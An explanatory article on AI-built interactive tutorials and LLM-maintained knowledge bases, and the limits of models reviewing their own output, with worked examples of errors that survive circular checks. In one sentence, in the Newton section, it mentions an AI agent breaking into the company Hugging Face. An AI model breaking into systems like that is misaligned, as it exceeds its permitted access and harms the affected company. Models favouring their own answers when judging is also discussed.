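# AI-Generated Tutorials and Knowledge Bases, and the Problem of AI Checking AI

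## What is being built and what counts as checking it

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text and code in reply to instructions. An LLM with access to a computer's files and command line can build software, lessons with working simulations and quizzes, and reference collections of linked notes that it keeps current. People who request such material often ask the same LLM, or a similar one, to check it. The reliability of that check depends on what evidence the checker has besides its own training.

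### Models, coding assistants and sessions

An LLM continues a piece of text. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Chat works the same way. The chat software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model continues it with the next reply. The model keeps no record of the conversation between replies, so the software has to send the whole conversation each time.

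A coding assistant is an LLM that can read and write files, run commands and see the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools. When the model's reply requests one, the software runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating until a reply requests no tools. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison calls code execution the defining capability because it lets an assistant keep revising a program until it demonstrably works. Execution is less useful for checking prose, since a web page can load without errors and still display a false sentence.

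A session is one conversation with a model. A new session has no memory of earlier ones unless it receives text from them, and coding assistants carry some of that text over. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each session loads a file of standing instructions and up to 200 lines (or 25 kilobytes) of notes that the assistant saved in earlier sessions, but not the earlier conversations themselves. The assistant can also read any files an earlier session left in the folder. The next session therefore starts with any mistakes in those notes or files.

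Models state falsehoods in the same even tone as facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors, known as hallucinations, to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's name, for example, doesn't help predict their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, and models repeat some of them.

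Later training refines the model, but developers judge the result largely by tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten well-known tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. If the tests deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess was more than 90% likely to be right.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a scale for rating how reliable a model seems to its users, cites a proof that no LLM can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system which answers a fixed list of questions and declines the rest would never hallucinate. That is true, but such a system is little help to someone who wants a lesson, because a lesson has to cover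 its subject. On a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest share of right answers, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining, among all those it fails to get right.

### Two products and their readers

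An interactive tutorial is usually a web page with explanatory text, a simulation that the learner can operate, and a quiz, though some have only one or two of these parts. The quiz marks the learner against an answer key, the stored correct answers. In *Interactive explanations*, Willison wanted to know how programs arrange the words in a word cloud. Claude Code wrote a working program and a report, but the report's description of the layout as "Archimedean spiral placement with per-word random angular offset" did not help him much. He asked for a walkthrough of the code, and then for an animation. The animation made the method clear to him by showing the program testing positions for each word along an outward spiral until it finds a free one.

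A knowledge base is a store of linked pages. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) proposed a version that a model writes and maintains, while the user rarely writes anything. The user collects source documents. The model writes summaries and topic pages from these documents but never alters them. A single new source may change 10 to 15 pages. The user then asks questions about the pages, and good answers can become new pages. Occasionally the user also asks for a lint, a check of the whole store for contradictions, broken links, outdated claims and gaps.

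The reader of either product is badly placed to judge it, since people ask for tutorials on what they do not yet know. An explanation can make sense to the reader and still be wrong. Willison had a safeguard that most learners lack, because his subject was a program and he could run it. He also recommends having an assistant write a walkthrough of code in a new language, and he learned a good deal about Swift, Apple's programming language, this way. This seems a sensible way to learn, but the reader depends on the walkthrough for the very facts it might get wrong.

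Readers can't spot errors in AI-generated text from its style. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a handbook chapter for researchers, points out that an invented citation looks exactly like a real one. Learners can still notice a frozen simulation or two paragraphs that contradict each other, but experiments have to measure how often they notice other errors. The owner of a knowledge base is somewhat better off because the original documents are on the same disk, but the summaries are there so that nobody has to reread them.

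### Three kinds of check

The cheapest check is to ask an LLM to read the material and report problems. In self-review, the same model that produced the work checks it. Fresh-session review is self-review in a new session, where the model sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. Cross-model review uses a different model, usually from another developer and so from another model family. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share much of their training data and methods. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, says that model judges are flexible and can grasp nuance, but that their verdicts vary from run to run and people need to calibrate them against human graders.

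A deterministic check uses ordinary software that follows fixed rules and gives the same result every time. It can establish whether code runs, a link works, or a column of figures adds up. These checks are fast and cheap, but they test only what someone wrote them to test. If a model wrote the test, the model also chose the expected answer. A script that checks whether a quiz accepts the answer in its key will pass even if that answer is wrong.

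The remaining kind of check is comparison with a source or with a competent person's judgement. MIDAS requires going back to the original, because a model's description of a source is not the source. By the same reasoning, a model-written page does not become a source when somebody files it in a knowledge base. Anthropic's guide treats expert human judgement as the gold standard, though it is slow and expensive.

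In practice the kinds get mixed up, and software encourages this. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) sorts an assistant's tools into observers, which report on the outside world (a database query, a sensor), computations, which transform those reports by fixed rules, and generators, such as LLMs, which produce new claims. The paper criticizes common agent software for returning the output of all three in the same form. One model's assessment of a claim then reaches another model in the same form as an observer's report.

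Circular checking is checking in which every judge is a model likely to share the author's mistakes, with no outside source, test or person involved. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on scoring reports automatically, notes that this can happen by accident, when the writer and the scorer use the same underlying model or a similar prompt. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) provides direct evidence that models are partial judges. Eight models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. On one set of specialist questions, all eight favoured their own, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than outside judges did. This measures only preference, and a judge that favours its own answers might still catch a wrong dose in one of them.

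Romanchuk and Bondar hold that a second model's agreement adds no justification, however good the models become, because it adds no new observation. That conclusion follows from their definition of justification, and they offer no measurements. MIDAS holds that agreement between models gives "modest additional confidence", but less than a source would. The second view is the better guide, but how much confidence agreement adds depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose a tutorial contains ten wrong claims and the reviewing model misses three errors in ten, at random. About three survive. Now suppose the reviewing model would have made eight of the ten claims itself. At least eight are likely to survive, and the reviewer's approval gives the reader almost no information about them. Errors that two models make, or miss, together more often than chance would produce are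 called correlated errors.

### A wrong claim that everything confirms

In an invented example, a student asks a coding assistant for an interactive tutorial on estimating a population's variance from a sample. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance of the population's values from their mean, μ. The student has only n values drawn at random, and the mean of those values, x̄. The tutorial has the student add up the squared deviations from x̄ and divide by n, and describes the result as an unbiased estimate of σ², one that is right on average over many samples.

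It is not. The right divisor is n − 1. The sample mean lies at the centre of the sample, wherever the sample happened to fall, so deviations from it come out too small. Some algebra shows by how much:

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

For independent draws, the left side is nσ² on average. The last term is σ² on average, since the mean of n draws has variance σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the tutorial's sum, so dividing by n gives estimates that average (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With samples of five, the student's estimates will average 80% of it.

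The false sentence is easy to accept because similar statements are true. Dividing by n is correct when one knows the population mean and measures deviations from it. With a sample of a thousand, it hardly matters whether one divides by n or n − 1.

Suppose an AI assistant writes a tutorial that says to divide by n for an unbiased estimate of variance, when the correct divisor is n − 1. The quiz's answer key makes the same error, so a student who remembers n − 1 is marked wrong. The student later has the assistant file the lesson in a knowledge base, where the page on variance repeats the error. Checking the tutorial, answer key and page for contradictions won't reveal the error, because all three agree.

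A current assistant would very probably get this fact right. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get facts wrong when their training text repeats them often, and n − 1 is standard in statistics textbooks. The example is useful because a reader can verify it in a few lines, but the mistakes that cause trouble in practice will tend to be more obscure. The student could ask the assistant to reread the lesson, open a new session, try another developer's model, run a simulation, look in a textbook or find a statistician. These options require very different amounts of effort, and nothing in the lesson shows which of them would be enough.

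### Measuring a reviewer

To learn what share of mistakes a reviewer catches, an experimenter has to know how many there are. The usual device is the planted error, a known mistake that the experimenter puts into a text on purpose. Suppose a tutorial contains five. The reviewer reports four problems, of which two are planted errors and two are false alarms. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real errors, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. F1 combines them into a single score:

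F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose five of a tutorial's hundred sentences are wrong. A reviewer that flagged all hundred would have perfect recall but an F1 under 10%. If it flagged only one sentence, and that sentence was wrong, it would have perfect precision but an F1 of 33%.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) applied the method to 30 pieces (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them under four arrangements. On average, a review reported four to six problems per piece, only about one of which matched a planted error, and F1 stayed below 30% under every arrangement. Newer models would presumably do better.

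Precision measured against planted errors can be too low, because a report that matches no planted error counts as a false alarm even if the reviewer has found a genuine mistake. Measured recall can be too high, because a model that catches most planted errors may still miss the ones it would have written itself. Whoever plants an error knows it is an error, whereas the claim about n got into the student's tutorial because the assistant produced it as true.

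## How a coding assistant builds an interactive tutorial

The false claim about n could have entered the student's tutorial at several points. To build a lesson, an assistant reads the source material, plans the explanation, writes the page, the simulation code and the quiz questions, and decides which answers are right. Some people review the work at every stage, while others see only the finished page.

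### The request

A prompt for a tutorial can be a couple of sentences long. In *Using Claude Code*, Thariq Shihipar (2026) gives an example prompt about a rate limiter, the part of a program that caps how many requests it accepts in a given time. He asks Claude to read the relevant code and make a single web page with a diagram, three or four annotated excerpts and a list of "gotchas", for someone who will read it once.

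Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, argues for requesting HTML, the language of web pages, instead of Markdown, the lightly formatted plain text that assistants often produce. HTML can hold drawings, colour and sliders, but he prefers it mainly because he reads it. He tends not to read Markdown files of more than a hundred lines, and as Claude took on more work he noticed that he was reading its plans less closely. This matters because people can only correct what they read. But HTML doesn't make the content more accurate, and Shihipar now usually asks Claude to edit these files instead of doing it by hand, so most of his corrections pass through the model too.

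In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Geoffrey Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, describes a longer request that he uses every day. He uses it to get an explanation whenever an assistant has changed a program, and he published it as *Explain Diff* (a diff is a list of the lines that changed). It specifies a single HTML file with a description of the existing system, the idea behind the change with small made-up examples, a walk through the code in a sensible order, and a five-question quiz. One of his pages explains a change that makes a video game's garden look three-dimensional. It covers the game engine and the drawing technique before any code, and the reader can drag rocks and watch their coordinates change.

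Litt wants to understand an assistant's work so that he can participate in the project. He thinks the reason people often give, that they want to verify the work, is slightly wrong, because assistants are getting better at verifying their own work. A project takes many rounds with the assistant, and someone who lacks the concepts to think about the system will struggle to come up with the next idea. Litt relates this to what Willison calls cognitive debt, the problems caused by losing track of how your code works. Willison makes an exception for simple code, such as a script that fetches some data and prints it, because trying it out is enough.

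Litt's argument would hold even if assistants never made mistakes, but he still needs to verify the assistant's pages because he gets many of his concepts from them. If a page misdescribes the system, he will plan the next change around the wrong description. Reading the diff after the explanation gives him some protection.

### Reading the sources

Willison had Claude Code write a slide app for a talk and paid no attention to the code. After publishing the app, he realised he didn't know how it worked. In *Linear walkthroughs*, he describes starting a new session and asking for an explanation of the whole program. In the prompt, which appears in full in the page's edit history, *Changes to Linear walkthroughs* (2026), he told Claude to read the source, plan the walkthrough, and write it with Showboat, a tool that runs commands and puts their output into a document. Claude was to excerpt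 the code using standard commands that print parts of a file ("sed or grep or cat or whatever you need").

Willison wanted Claude to copy the code with commands because a model can make mistakes when it retypes code. He reported that the method worked very well, and the walkthrough covered all six of the app's Swift files. But the commands ensure only that the excerpts match the code. Claude still wrote the text between them, which can misdescribe the code, though a reader who knows Swift can check it against the excerpts.

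A page can also be accurate but stress the wrong thing. In May 2026 Willison gave GPT-5.5 a short, deliberately obscure script that exploits a flaw in Linux, and asked for a rich interactive explanation. He thought the page was pretty good, but wished he had told the model to focus on the exploit rather than the Python code around it. A beginner might not have known enough to notice the problem.

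For subjects other than code, the material has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Build interactive diagram tools*, a guide for users, recommends pasting in a whole textbook chapter or set of lecture notes, because Claude works better from a complete source than from the user's summary. If the user supplies nothing and the assistant doesn't search, the model writes from its training, and there is no particular source to check the lesson against.

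### The outline

Steven Ge (2025), in *How Claude Code helped me create these tutorials*, describes a process that pauses for approval before the writing starts. After spending two hours on a video call trying to help a research assistant install Claude Code, Ge decided to make tutorials for complete beginners. He produced the first few by prompting Claude one step at a time. Then he had Claude save the procedure as a command, a stored prompt he can call by name.

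The command has Claude search the web for current versions and methods, report what it learned and propose an outline. Ge reviews the outline and asks for changes, often several times. Once he approves it, Claude writes the tutorial in a fixed format, with key concepts, numbered steps and a troubleshooting section. He made more than 20 English tutorials in under two weeks, including the time he spent on the commands.

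A missing step or a bad order is easy to fix in the outline, since Claude hasn't yet written anything that depends on it. But a misread source is hard to catch at this stage, because Ge sees Claude's summary of the web pages and would have to open the pages himself to check it.

### The page and its simulation

Willison got his word-cloud animation by pasting a link to Claude Code's walkthrough of the program into a session and asking for an animated explanation. An animation made this way can repeat any mistake in the walkthrough. It can also add new ones, because it is usually a separate program from the one it explains and may run smoothly while showing a procedure that the original doesn't follow.

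Litt avoids part of this problem by having the assistant put controls on the real program. When he was writing an interpreter for Prolog, a programming language based on logic, he couldn't picture what was happening inside it. With an assistant, he built a debugger that let him move back and forth through the program's actual steps and see which rule applied at each one. On another occasion, Claude wrote a script to move his website to an unfamiliar framework, and he could say only "I guess that looks about right". He asked for a kind of video game in which he moved the site himself, one step at a time, with the old and new versions side by side.

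In both cases Litt was watching the program run, so a fault in it had a fair chance of appearing on the screen. This isn't possible with many subjects, such as the brain, where the lesson has no underlying program to run.

Anthropic's guide handles such a subject by having Claude use existing drawings. In its example, an anatomy explorer, the user names two drawings, one of the male body and one of the brain, and tells Claude not to make any diagrams itself. The structures in these drawings have identifiers from UBERON, a catalogue of anatomical parts, so the program can match each shape to an organ.

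The text has no such protection. The sample prompt includes a request for "content rich enough to actually learn from" but none of that content, so Claude writes entries for about 40 structures, covering their functions, clinical relevance and quick facts. When a learner points at an organ, the app shows an identifier that came with the drawing next to a function that Claude wrote, and the learner can't tell that the identifier is much better supported.

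### The quiz and its answer key

The guide's next prompt adds a quiz in which the learner reads a description or function and picks the matching structure. The answer key comes from the entries Claude has already written. A further prompt turns the same entries into a printed study guide and a set of flashcards for Anki, a program that repeats each card over time. Anthropic presents this shared data as an advantage, and it does keep the terminology consistent. But it also copies any error in an entry into the matching panel, quiz question, study guide page and flashcard, so they all agree with one another even though they are wrong.

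Litt won't send code to colleagues until he has passed the quiz on it, and he follows the same rule when he reviews theirs. He calls the quiz a speed regulator, because work with an assistant can otherwise go faster than he can understand it.

Some people who tried *Explain Diff* found that they could pass the quiz without understanding anything. One said the correct answer was always the longest, so there was no need to read the question. Another noticed that it was usually the second option. A third user rewrote the instructions so that the assistant shuffles the options, keeps them similar in length and bases each wrong one on a real misunderstanding. Another moved the page layout and the shuffling into an ordinary script, which handles both consistently.

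These changes make the quiz harder to pass by guessing, but they do little to ensure that the answer key is correct. The rewritten instructions include a check that the quiz responds to clicks and a warning against claims that the code doesn't support, but none of the quiz rules require the assistant to check the answer key against the code.

### The trial run and the revision

Some faults appear only when somebody opens the page. In Anthropic's example, every shape in the anatomical drawings is invisible by default. According to the guide, if the user doesn't mention this in the prompt, Claude writes code that runs without an error but produces a blank screen. The assistant or the user has to look at the page to catch the fault.

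Ge checks tutorials with a command called /review-tutorial. To make it, he asked Claude to "create a slash command to review tutorials" and gave no further specifications. Claude wrote a procedure with more than 30 criteria, covering content, formatting, suitability for beginners, technical accuracy and writing. When Ge runs the command, Claude checks a tutorial against these criteria and reports what it finds. After Ge approves the changes, Claude makes them.

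Claude reviews its own work against a checklist that it also wrote. Ge built the review mainly for consistency, because Claude didn't always follow his format and the format kept changing. The criteria for technical accuracy include correct commands and a current description of the screen, but Ge doesn't describe Claude carrying out the tutorial's instructions as part of the review.

While making a tutorial, Ge tries its steps himself in a separate terminal, the window where one types commands. This is a strong check for this kind of tutorial because a wrong command will usually fail when he runs it, but it doesn't show whether the paragraph on key concepts is right.

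He gives the translations less attention. Claude translated 25 tutorials into two languages in 15 minutes. Another command compares each translation with the English original and corrects it. Claude then polishes the translation without looking at the English, so any change in meaning it introduces will stay until somebody next runs the comparison.

Claude Code also drafted Ge's article about this work, over several rounds of prompting. The article reports 81 translated tutorials in five languages and, a few paragraphs later, 81 in three. The inconsistency is harmless, but it remained after the revisions even though a careful reader could have found it without outside knowledge.

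Revision also deals with lessons that are accurate but teach badly. In *I Can Build Courses in Hours Now* (2026), Matthew Rhoads, who trains teachers, reports that he can finish a course in a day when it used to take between one and six months. But a draft may have 50 practice questions where ten well-ordered ones would teach more, or a quiz that looks demanding but whose answers all appear word for word in the reading. He recognises these problems from years of studying how people learn, and says that the AI didn't give him that knowledge.

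The historian Robert Voss used ChatGPT to build two websites for a 15-week course on the American West, one for teachers and one for students. According to OpenAI's *Skills Jams and Education Plugins* (2026), the first version looked like a solid traditional course. Voss reworked it so that students could use AI but still had to reason in class to earn their marks. The teachers' site includes validation reports, though OpenAI doesn't explain what they test or who wrote them. Rhoads and Voss are both experts revising material in their own field, whereas people who ask for a tutorial are usually new to the subject.

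### Lessons in consumer apps

People no longer need a coding assistant to get such a lesson. OpenAI's *New ways to learn and teach with ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) introduced a plugin that makes study guides, quizzes, flashcards and interactive visual explanations from sources college students choose. A companion plugin helps college teachers make interactive websites. ChatGPT also offers interactive quizzes, and OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) announced interactive modules for more than 70 concepts, including Ohm's law and compound interest. OpenAI names many of the concepts, which suggests it prepared these modules in advance. If so, an expert could check each module once for all users.

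That isn't possible with visuals a model makes on the spot. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* describes graphics that appear within a chat, on all plans, whether or not the user asks for one. They change or disappear as the conversation goes on. Android Authority reported that Google's Gemini app can also generate simulations, such as a double-slit experiment with adjustable variables.

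Google also has a product closer to a full course, described in *5 ways to learn with study notebooks in the Gemini app* (Walport, 2026). A student uploads class materials, and Gemini generates a diagnostic quiz, short lessons on the student's weak points and more quizzes. The model writes the questions for a student's own course, but for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, Google draws on questions from The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company. Google's search engine can also produce a practice quiz on request, with explanations for each response.

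### Where errors enter

The table gives an invented example of an error at each stage.

| Stage | Example of an error | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sources | The assistant reads the manual for an old version of a program | A coherent lesson whose steps fail on the new version |
| Explanation | The text says that dividing by n gives an unbiased estimate | A sentence in the same tone as the true ones around it |
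| Simulation code | A slider has no effect, or a formula lacks a term | A dead slider, or smooth motion at the wrong speed |
| Figure | A label points to the neighbouring organ | A neat, labelled diagram |
| Answer key | The key gives n as the right divisor | "Incorrect" next to a correct answer, often with a reason |

Learners will probably notice the dead slider, and they will notice the outdated steps if they try them. The other errors look like ordinary parts of a lesson.

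Simulations deserve particular suspicion because they look like evidence. *InteractScience* (2025) found that most models of the time failed to build a correct web demonstration of a block on a slope. Some pages had controls that did nothing, and others had the physics wrong. A block sliding down a slope of angle θ accelerates at

a = g(sin θ − f cos θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and f measures the friction. Suppose the assistant leaves out cos θ and writes g(sin θ − f). With a slope of 30° and f = 0.3, the block should accelerate at 2.36 metres per second squared. The faulty simulation gives 1.96, about 17% too little. The block still speeds up when the learner steepens the slope, and still slows down when the learner adds friction. Everything behaves as expected, but the acceleration is wrong on every slope that has any friction.

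Researchers have had to devise tests for this kind of material. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) argues that well-known coding tests ignore whether a page responds to its user, so it has models build complete interactive applications from scientific papers. *LivePhys* (2026) presents a system for turning physics diagrams into simulations. It measures the share of simulations that run, the share whose starting layout matches the diagram, and the share whose controls affect the right quantities. The general-purpose models it tested often wrote valid code but put objects in the wrong places. Those models date from 2024, and current ones should do much better. But none of the three scores directly measures whether the objects then move correctly.

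A wrong answer key does more damage than a wrong sentence, which a student who knows better can ignore. When that student correctly answers n − 1, the quiz marks the answer as a mistake and may explain why. Many students would accept the correction, since they are taking the quiz to find their mistakes. A student who believed the false sentence gets full marks. Under Litt's rule, someone who understood the code couldn't share it until they spotted the faulty question or learned to give the wrong answer.

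A wrong answer key can also affect later lessons when software uses quiz results to choose them. Google's study notebooks sort topics into "Strengths" and "Focus areas", update these lists after each quiz and recommend what to study next. If the key is wrong, a topic the student has mastered could become a focus area, and the next lesson would teach the mistake again.

A model that marks answers without a stored key can do the same harm. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined an LLM's feedback on 38 statistics exam tasks. The feedback was free of errors on 13 tasks, but two tasks drew more than 30 faulty responses each. Some of the faulty feedback rejected correct answers. Errors clustered this way affect many students on the same question, and if most of the class is marked wrong, it may look as if the class hasn't understood the question.

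Answer keys can be wrong even when AI didn't write them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on existing statistics exams, then checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exam materials. This check found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. One keyed answer was that a study supported neither type of inference, although it did support an inference about the population. The models' answers exposed these errors by differing from the key, but a model that answers its own quiz will tend to agree with the key it wrote.

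## How an AI-maintained knowledge base is built and checks itself

A learner may read a tutorial only once, but an assistant rereads a knowledge base's pages whenever it answers a question from them. Once the student saves the variance lesson there, the assistant can use the lesson's false claim about n in later answers. A knowledge base therefore has to be checked repeatedly, and people usually give that job to the model that wrote the pages.

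### Karpathy's pattern

Karpathy posted *LLM Wiki* on 4 April 2026 as an "idea file" for people to paste into a coding assistant, which then works out the details with them. It describes three layers: sources that the model never alters, pages that the model writes from those sources, and a file of rules that Karpathy calls the schema. The schema sets out how the model should lay out pages and what it should do when a new source arrives. The user and the model revise it together as they learn what suits the subject.

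The model can rewrite the pages but is not allowed to change the sources, so the pages can be checked against something fixed.

The system also has three operations. To ingest a source, the user puts it in the folder and asks the model to process it. The model reads it, discusses the main points with the user, writes a summary page, updates the index, revises the other pages that the source affects and adds an entry to a log. To answer a query, the model looks through the index, which lists every page with a one-line summary, then opens the relevant pages and writes an answer with citations. Karpathy finds that the index is enough for about a hundred sources and a few hundred pages. Larger wikis need a search tool.

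The third operation is the lint, in which the model looks for contradictions, outdated claims, gaps, pages that no other page links to, missing cross-references, and concepts without a page of their own. Karpathy's list doesn't include rereading the old sources to check that the pages report them correctly.

### How this differs from searching the documents

The usual way to question a collection of documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts the documents into passages, finds the ones most similar to the question and gives them to a model, which writes an answer. Karpathy complains that nothing accumulates from one question to the next. If a question draws on five documents, the model has to find and connect the pieces every time. In a wiki, the model makes many of these connections when it ingests the sources and reuses them in later sessions.

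In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from LLM-Wiki, a system they built at Tencent. The question was which of two films, *The Gamecock* or *Monster A Go-Go*, had the older director. RAG found the passages on both films but missed the directors' biographies because they don't resemble the question, so the model answered wrongly. With the wiki, the model followed links from the films to their directors, compared the birth dates and answered correctly.

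But the model then answers from a paraphrase, whereas RAG gives it the original wording. If the model misreads a source during ingestion, the error stays on the page and can affect answers in later sessions, while a misreading during RAG affects only one answer.

Karpathy reported that a well-kept wiki answers questions better than RAG at about 100 articles, or 400,000 words. Results from later tests are more mixed. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a wiki that Claude Opus 5 built over 128 sessions from about 350,000 internal company files. On 25 questions, answers met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone, 48% with the finished wiki alone, and 61% with both. On legal questions about mergers, where the answers were spread over several documents, the wiki scored 87% and search scored 73%. The wiki added nothing when a single document held the answer.

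*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared the two methods on 13 questions about 24 research papers. Two model judges rated the wiki's answers far higher for connecting papers, but a version of RAG that first split each question into smaller ones closed about 94% of that gap. The wiki also used about 21 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per question as ordinary RAG. A wiki seems to help most with questions that span many documents, though a better search may do nearly as well on those.

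### What is left to the person

In Karpathy's division of labour, the person chooses the sources, directs the analysis and asks the questions, and the model does everything else. In practice Karpathy does more than this. He prefers to add sources one at a time, read the summaries, check the updates and tell the model what to emphasise, though he mentions that one can also add many sources at once with less supervision.

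Reading along is a good check, since the user can compare the new summary with the source. It is also a lot of work, because if each source changes 10 to 15 pages, a hundred sources produce 1,000 to 1,500 page revisions. Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value. People may well stop reviewing for the same reason.

In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes a different compromise. He started his wiki with the whole archive of his newsletter, Platformer, from which Claude extracted the people, companies and concepts he had covered since 2020. Each morning he saves a selection of news stories, and a script fits them into the wiki. After just over a month it had more than 1,440 pages, and the one on Meta runs to over 12,000 words.

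Newton found the wiki most useful for complicated stories that developed over weeks, such as an AI agent's break-in at the company Hugging Face. Before writing or recording a podcast, he reread the page and opened the original sources "to make sure nothing I was about to say was hallucinated". He says the wiki still saved him a great deal of time. But it needs almost constant maintenance. Pages grow too long, errors in the code stop some of its processes, and Claude's prose was so compressed that he had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite much of the system.

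Newton focuses his effort on the claims he is about to make in public, where a mistake would harm him most. This is sensible, but it leaves the rest of the 1,440 pages to the model. He reported on many of the events the pages cover, so he has a fair chance of noticing errors about them.

### Tencent's Error Book

Ming and colleagues automated the lint. For each new passage, their system has the model choose up to five existing pages, write new or revised ones, and update the index. The system then checks the result and records any errors in a file called the Error Book. They sort the errors into seven types. The table shows how the system finds each type, and that type's lowest and highest share of all detected errors across the four wikis.

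| Error | How the system finds it | Share of detected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a page that doesn't exist | Script compares links with files | 29.1–63.8% |
| Source reference in the wrong format | Script checks the pattern | 18.9–28.5% |
| Index that doesn't match the files | Script compares the two | 2.2–10.9% |
| Page with a required section missing | Script checks against a template | 2.1–9.1% |
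| Change to a page the model hadn't selected | Script compares two lists | 2.4–3.6% |
| Fact that the cited source doesn't support | Model compares page and source | 5.8–12.7% |
| Contradiction between pages | Consistency check on a sample of pages | 1.9–7.3% |

An entry in the Error Book passes through five stages. First, a script finds an error, for example a link to a biography that doesn't exist. The system then identifies a cause, which might be that the model added the link without checking the index. It turns the cause into a rule: "NEVER create a link to a page not present in _index.md". It adds this and every other open rule to the prompt for later batches. Every ten batches, it rechecks the affected pages and closes the entry if the error is gone. These rules can also prevent the same mistake on new pages, whereas an ordinary lint only cleans up existing ones.

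After every batch, ordinary code fixes broken links, formatting and the index. At longer intervals, the model fixes problems that require reading the text, such as unsupported facts, contradictions and missing pages. Repairs can introduce new errors, so the code and the model alternate for three rounds at the end.

Ming and colleagues tested LLM-Wiki on 500 questions from each of three public question sets that require combining facts from several passages. They scored answers by F1, which here measures an answer's word overlap with a reference answer. LLM-Wiki scored 83.9%, 73.9% and 91.1%, beating the best competing system by 2.0, 8.1 and 6.4 points. Without the Error Book, LLM-Wiki scored 3.4 to 4.0 points lower.

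One model, GLM-5.1, wrote the pages, repaired them and answered the questions. The reference answers came with the public question sets and GLM-5.1 had no part in them, so the test was not circular. The drop without the Error Book is therefore evidence that it helps.

It is weaker evidence that the repairs made the pages more accurate. The model navigates the wiki by following links, so repairing them should improve its answers even if no fact on any page changes. It can also sometimes answer from memory, whatever the page contains. GLM-5.1 scored between 45.6% and 63.8% with no documents.

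The table is easy to misread in the same way, because its counts depend on how each kind of error is found. Broken links are the largest group in every wiki, and a script should find all of them by comparing every link with the list of files. Unsupported facts are a small group, but one is counted only if the model notices it, so the low count doesn't show that the facts are mostly sound. A contradiction is counted only if the sample happens to include both pages. Ming and colleagues didn't plant errors to measure how many unsupported facts and contradictions the system misses.

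The check for unsupported facts can also miss errors. As the paper describes it, the model compares a page with a "source digest", a condensed version of the passage that the system stores alongside the full original. If the digest is inaccurate, a page can match it and still be wrong.

### A save that waits for a person

LLM-Wiki can run from start to finish without anyone approving a change. A commenter on Karpathy's page, hmbseaotter, built a wiki that stops and waits when it finds a serious conflict. When a source arrives, the model compares its claims with the 8 to 15 pages it affects and labels any contradiction as soft, scope-mismatch or hard. If the contradiction is soft or a scope mismatch, the model records and explains it, then continues. If it is hard, the model stops and writes the severity on the page with the line "Status: Unresolved".

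A commit saves a set of changes to the wiki's history. Before each one, a short Python script searches every page for those markings and blocks the commit if it finds an unresolved hard contradiction. No further sources go in until a person has resolved the conflict in the files and written down how. The script is deterministic and takes almost no compute to run.

However, the model assigns the labels, and the script can act only on those. Suppose the student adds a textbook chapter that gives n − 1 as the divisor, while the existing page has n. The model could plausibly label this a scope mismatch, since dividing by n is correct when the population mean is known. Both claims would then stay in the wiki, with a reasonable-sounding note on why they don't conflict, and the commit would go through.

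If the model does label the contradiction as hard, the student has to settle it. A contradiction shows that at least one of the two claims is wrong, but not which one. Finding n on three pages and n − 1 on one is no reason to prefer n if all three pages derive from the same lesson. Reading the chapter would show which is right. If the student instead asks the model to make the pages consistent, it might keep the wrong claim.

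The model also has to compare the right pages. A wiki with N pages has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so Newton's 1,440 pages form more than a million. To limit the work, hmbseaotter's periodic lint looks for contradictions only among pages that have changed since the last lint and the pages linked to them. It can miss a conflict between two old pages that are never checked together. The commenter acknowledges this and occasionally checks the whole wiki to reduce such misses.

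### Agreement and truth

Now suppose the student never adds the textbook chapter. The wiki has pages on variance, standard deviation and standard error (a measure of how far a sample's mean typically falls from the population's), and all three use the sample 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The mean is 6 and the squared deviations from it add up to 40. The variance page divides 40 by 5 and gets 8. The standard deviation page takes the square root of 8 and gets 2.83. The standard error page divides that by √5 and gets 1.26.

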